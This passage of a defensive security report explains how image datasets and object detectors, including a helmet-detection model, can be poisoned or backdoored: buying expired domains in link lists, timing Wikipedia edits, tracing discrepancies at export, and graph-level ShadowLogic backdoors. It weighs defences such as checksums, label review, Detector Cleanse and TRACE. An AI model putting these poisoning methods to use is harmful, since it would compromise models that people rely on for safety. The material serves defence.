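
At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of about 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M, or 0.01 per cent of the dataset, for a year. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six domains for each and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they poisoned none because they served no pictures.

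This is the attack in Crighton and colleagues' scenario about img2dataset. Carlini and colleagues show how much of a dataset an attacker could control and how little it would cost. About three-quarters of the requests to their domains came from img2dataset, so it was the right tool to name in the scenario.

Such a small share can be enough to make a model misclassify one chosen picture. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025 per cent) in a local copy of LAION-400M, trained a model on it that matches pictures to text, and succeeded 60 per cent of the time. That goal is much narrower than a backdoor that has to work in every frame of a video. All the shares in the table that $1,000 would buy are below the 0.9 per cent that Zhao and colleagues needed. An attacker might make up for this by choosing domains whose pictures have useful labels, or by targeting a smaller dataset that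 takes many pictures from one website.

An attacker who takes over a domain can't change the labels, but they are public, so the attacker can design the picture around them. If a box is labelled as a helmet, the attacker can supply a picture with a bare head in that box and the orange sticker just below it. Training on this picture has the same effect as changing the 6 to a 0.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had done this. In Conceptual Captions 3M, only one domain had both changed hands and served different pictures, and its new owner was showing advertisements. They also found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, though they inspected only a sample of the domains with changed pictures.

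An NDJSON dataset can store a link for each image, so an attacker who buys a domain in those links can replace individual pictures. Construction-PPE comes as a single archive, so this attack can't change individual pictures in it.

A related attack relies on timing. Wikipedia publishes copies of all its articles on a regular schedule, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would copy a particular article. An attacker could make a harmful edit just before then, and the copy would keep it even if an editor removed it from the live page minutes later. They estimate that this could work for 6.5 per cent of English articles. The helmet firm would be open to a similar attack if it copied site managers' uploads into the training set at a fixed time and reviewed them afterwards. It should copy only uploads that it has already reviewed and approved.

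### Backdoors that arrive in the model

A network trained on poisoned data stores the backdoor in its weights, so converting the file to safetensors or ONNX copies the backdoor too. A model can also carry a backdoor in its structure.

Finding 10 of the YOLOv7 review concerns models whose behaviour changes during export. YOLOv7 exports models to TorchScript by tracing, which records the operations a model performs on one example. If the model's code chooses between branches, such as one set of layers for bright pictures and another for dark ones, the trace keeps only the branch that the example took, and the exported model uses that branch for every picture.

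Trail of Bits used PyTorch's trace checker to generate an input for which the traced and untraced versions of a YOLOv7 model gave different outputs. An attacker could exploit this difference by publishing a model that gives correct outputs when engineers test the original and wrong ones only after they export it. YOLOv7 also saves and reloads the model before tracing it, which loses the warnings that would have pointed to the problem.

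For the short term, Crighton and colleagues recommend combining tracing with scripting, which translates the model's source code and so keeps both branches. For the long term, they recommend torch.compile, which speeds up a model inside a Python program, so a team that deploys to a machine without Python still needs some form of export. The helmet firm should run its whole validation set through the exported file and compare the boxes with the original model's. This would reveal a general change in behaviour, but not one that appears only with a trigger absent from the validation images.

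HiddenLayer's *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models* (October 2024) announced ShadowLogic, a technique in which the attacker implants a backdoor by editing the model's computation graph, the network of operations that an ONNX file stores. It requires no poisoned data or training. The added operations check the input for a trigger and, if they find it, override the normal result. In HiddenLayer's first example, a red square in the corner of a picture activated a backdoor in ResNet, an image classifier.

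HiddenLayer's *Agentic ShadowLogic* confirms that the company also did this with a YOLO model. According to SecurityWeek, that detector failed to find a person when the trigger was present and otherwise performed as well as an unaltered one. A rule that checks for particular red pixels would be unreliable with a real camera, because lighting changes colours, but SecurityWeek quotes HiddenLayer as saying an attacker can embed a whole second model to recognize the trigger. HiddenLayer's *Persistent Backdoors* calls these backdoors straightforward to implement and adds that ChatGPT can help.

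HiddenLayer says the backdoor survives further training and conversion to another format. This is plausible, because further training adjusts the weights but leaves the added operations in place. Extracting only the weights and loading them into a network built from trusted code, as the helmet project does with outside checkpoints, removes a backdoor in the graph but not one in the weights. A downloaded ONNX file can contain both.

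If the firm has to use a downloaded ONNX file, it can export the same architecture from the official code and compare the two graphs. Extra operations in the downloaded file that compare pixel values or choose between two results would need an explanation. Different exporter versions also produce slightly different graphs, so an engineer has to examine the differences.

### Fooling an unaltered model

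A detector trained on clean data can still be fooled. An adversarial example, such as a printed pattern that hides the person carrying it from the detector, is an input designed to exploit mistakes an ordinary model already makes. According to *TransCAB* (2022), such patterns can work on detectors in the physical world if the attacker designs them carefully. The attacker has to search for a pattern that works, whereas someone planting a backdoor can choose almost any trigger and train the model to respond to it.

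Backdoors and adversarial examples need different remedies, because cleaning the training data doesn't stop an adversarial example. If a sticker seems to make the detector miss bare heads, the engineers can test it on a second detector that they trained separately on trusted data. When Chan and colleagues tried their disappearance trigger on clean models, it worked for fewer than 5 per cent of objects. If the second detector also misses the heads, the sticker is probably an adversarial pattern or covers too much. If only the first detector misses them, a backdoor is more likely, though some adversarial patterns also work on just one model. A replayed camera stream involves neither a backdoor nor an adversarial example.

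### What each defence misses

If the people who make a list of links also publish a SHA-256 checksum of each picture as they collected it, a downloader can reject any picture that has since changed. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied now come with checksums, and the researchers added the check to img2dataset as an option. The check also rejects many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files, so a team that enforced the checksums would lose two-thirds of the dataset. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match one.

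The maintainers would have to calculate each picture's checksum when they collect the picture, because an attacker may be able to replace it before the dataset is released. Collecting the links for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so by its release in August 2022 an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1 per cent of its pictures for less than $1,000. Even a checksum calculated at collection doesn't detect a deliberately wrong label or a picture that was already malicious when collected.

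The helmet firm can check its labels by eye. If 12 of the 800 training pictures are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has about an 80 per cent chance of including at least one, though the reviewer still has to recognize it as an attack rather than an honest mistake. With so few pictures, it's better to check them all, which takes just over two hours at ten seconds each. Reviewers should look for missing boxes as well as wrong ones, since a deleted row leaves nothing on the screen to notice.

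Checking labels can't reveal poison in pictures that are labelled correctly. *TransCAB* describes such an attack with a T-shirt as the trigger. Dunnett and colleagues tested another, called Align, which puts triggers in the background of training pictures so that the network associates them with the absence of an object. Align made the network miss 32 to 38 per cent of objects in COCO, and 55 to 80 per cent when the researchers varied the size of the triggers during training. A reviewer might still notice the same odd pattern in many pictures.

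Detector Cleanse, a defence by Chan and colleagues, examines images while the detector is running. It blends pieces of other objects into each predicted box 100 times and measures the uncertainty of the class predictions. A small trigger keeps its effect through these changes, so the uncertainty is unusually low, or unusually high if the trigger makes objects vanish.

The test used 500 clean and 500 poisoned images. The reported accuracy and two error rates add up to 100 per cent, so the error rates seem to be shares of all 1,000 images. If so, at the middle setting the method missed 8 per cent of the poisoned images in the attack that makes objects appear and 15 per cent in the one that makes them vanish. It also flagged about 10 per cent of clean images, which would mean about three false alarms a second on a camera running at 30 frames per second.

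Detector Cleanse caught only five of 30 pictures with a changed class and one of 30 with a vanished person when tested against the umbrella backdoor. Zhao and colleagues think this is because blending in other objects breaks the arrangement of person and umbrella, so the detector behaves normally. They also argue that DJANGO, which tries to reconstruct a hidden trigger from the model, can't find their trigger because it looks for a small, fixed pattern. They report no detection rate for DJANGO.

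*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* introduces a newer method, TRACE. Dunnett and colleagues explain that TRACE changes the background around an object and checks whether the detector's confidence stays unusually steady. This suits a trigger on the object itself. It may fail when the trigger is an umbrella, because the umbrella is part of the background that TRACE changes.

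Continuing to train a suspect model on clean pictures removes some backdoors but not others. Chan and colleagues poisoned a model with COCO pictures, then trained it further on a clean dataset. The success rate of the class-changing attacks fell to between 14 and 18 per cent, but the trigger still made people appear 92 to 94 per cent of the time and vanish 51 to 63 per cent of the time. Dunnett and colleagues used only 50 or 100 clean pictures, and their disappearance attack still succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time in most cases.

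Retraining from random weights removes anything hidden in the old weights, but 800 pictures are too few to train a good detector that way. The firm could instead discard the suspect model, return to weights from a publisher it trusts, and train on pictures and labels that its own staff have checked. If it reused the old labels without checking them, training would reintroduce the backdoor.
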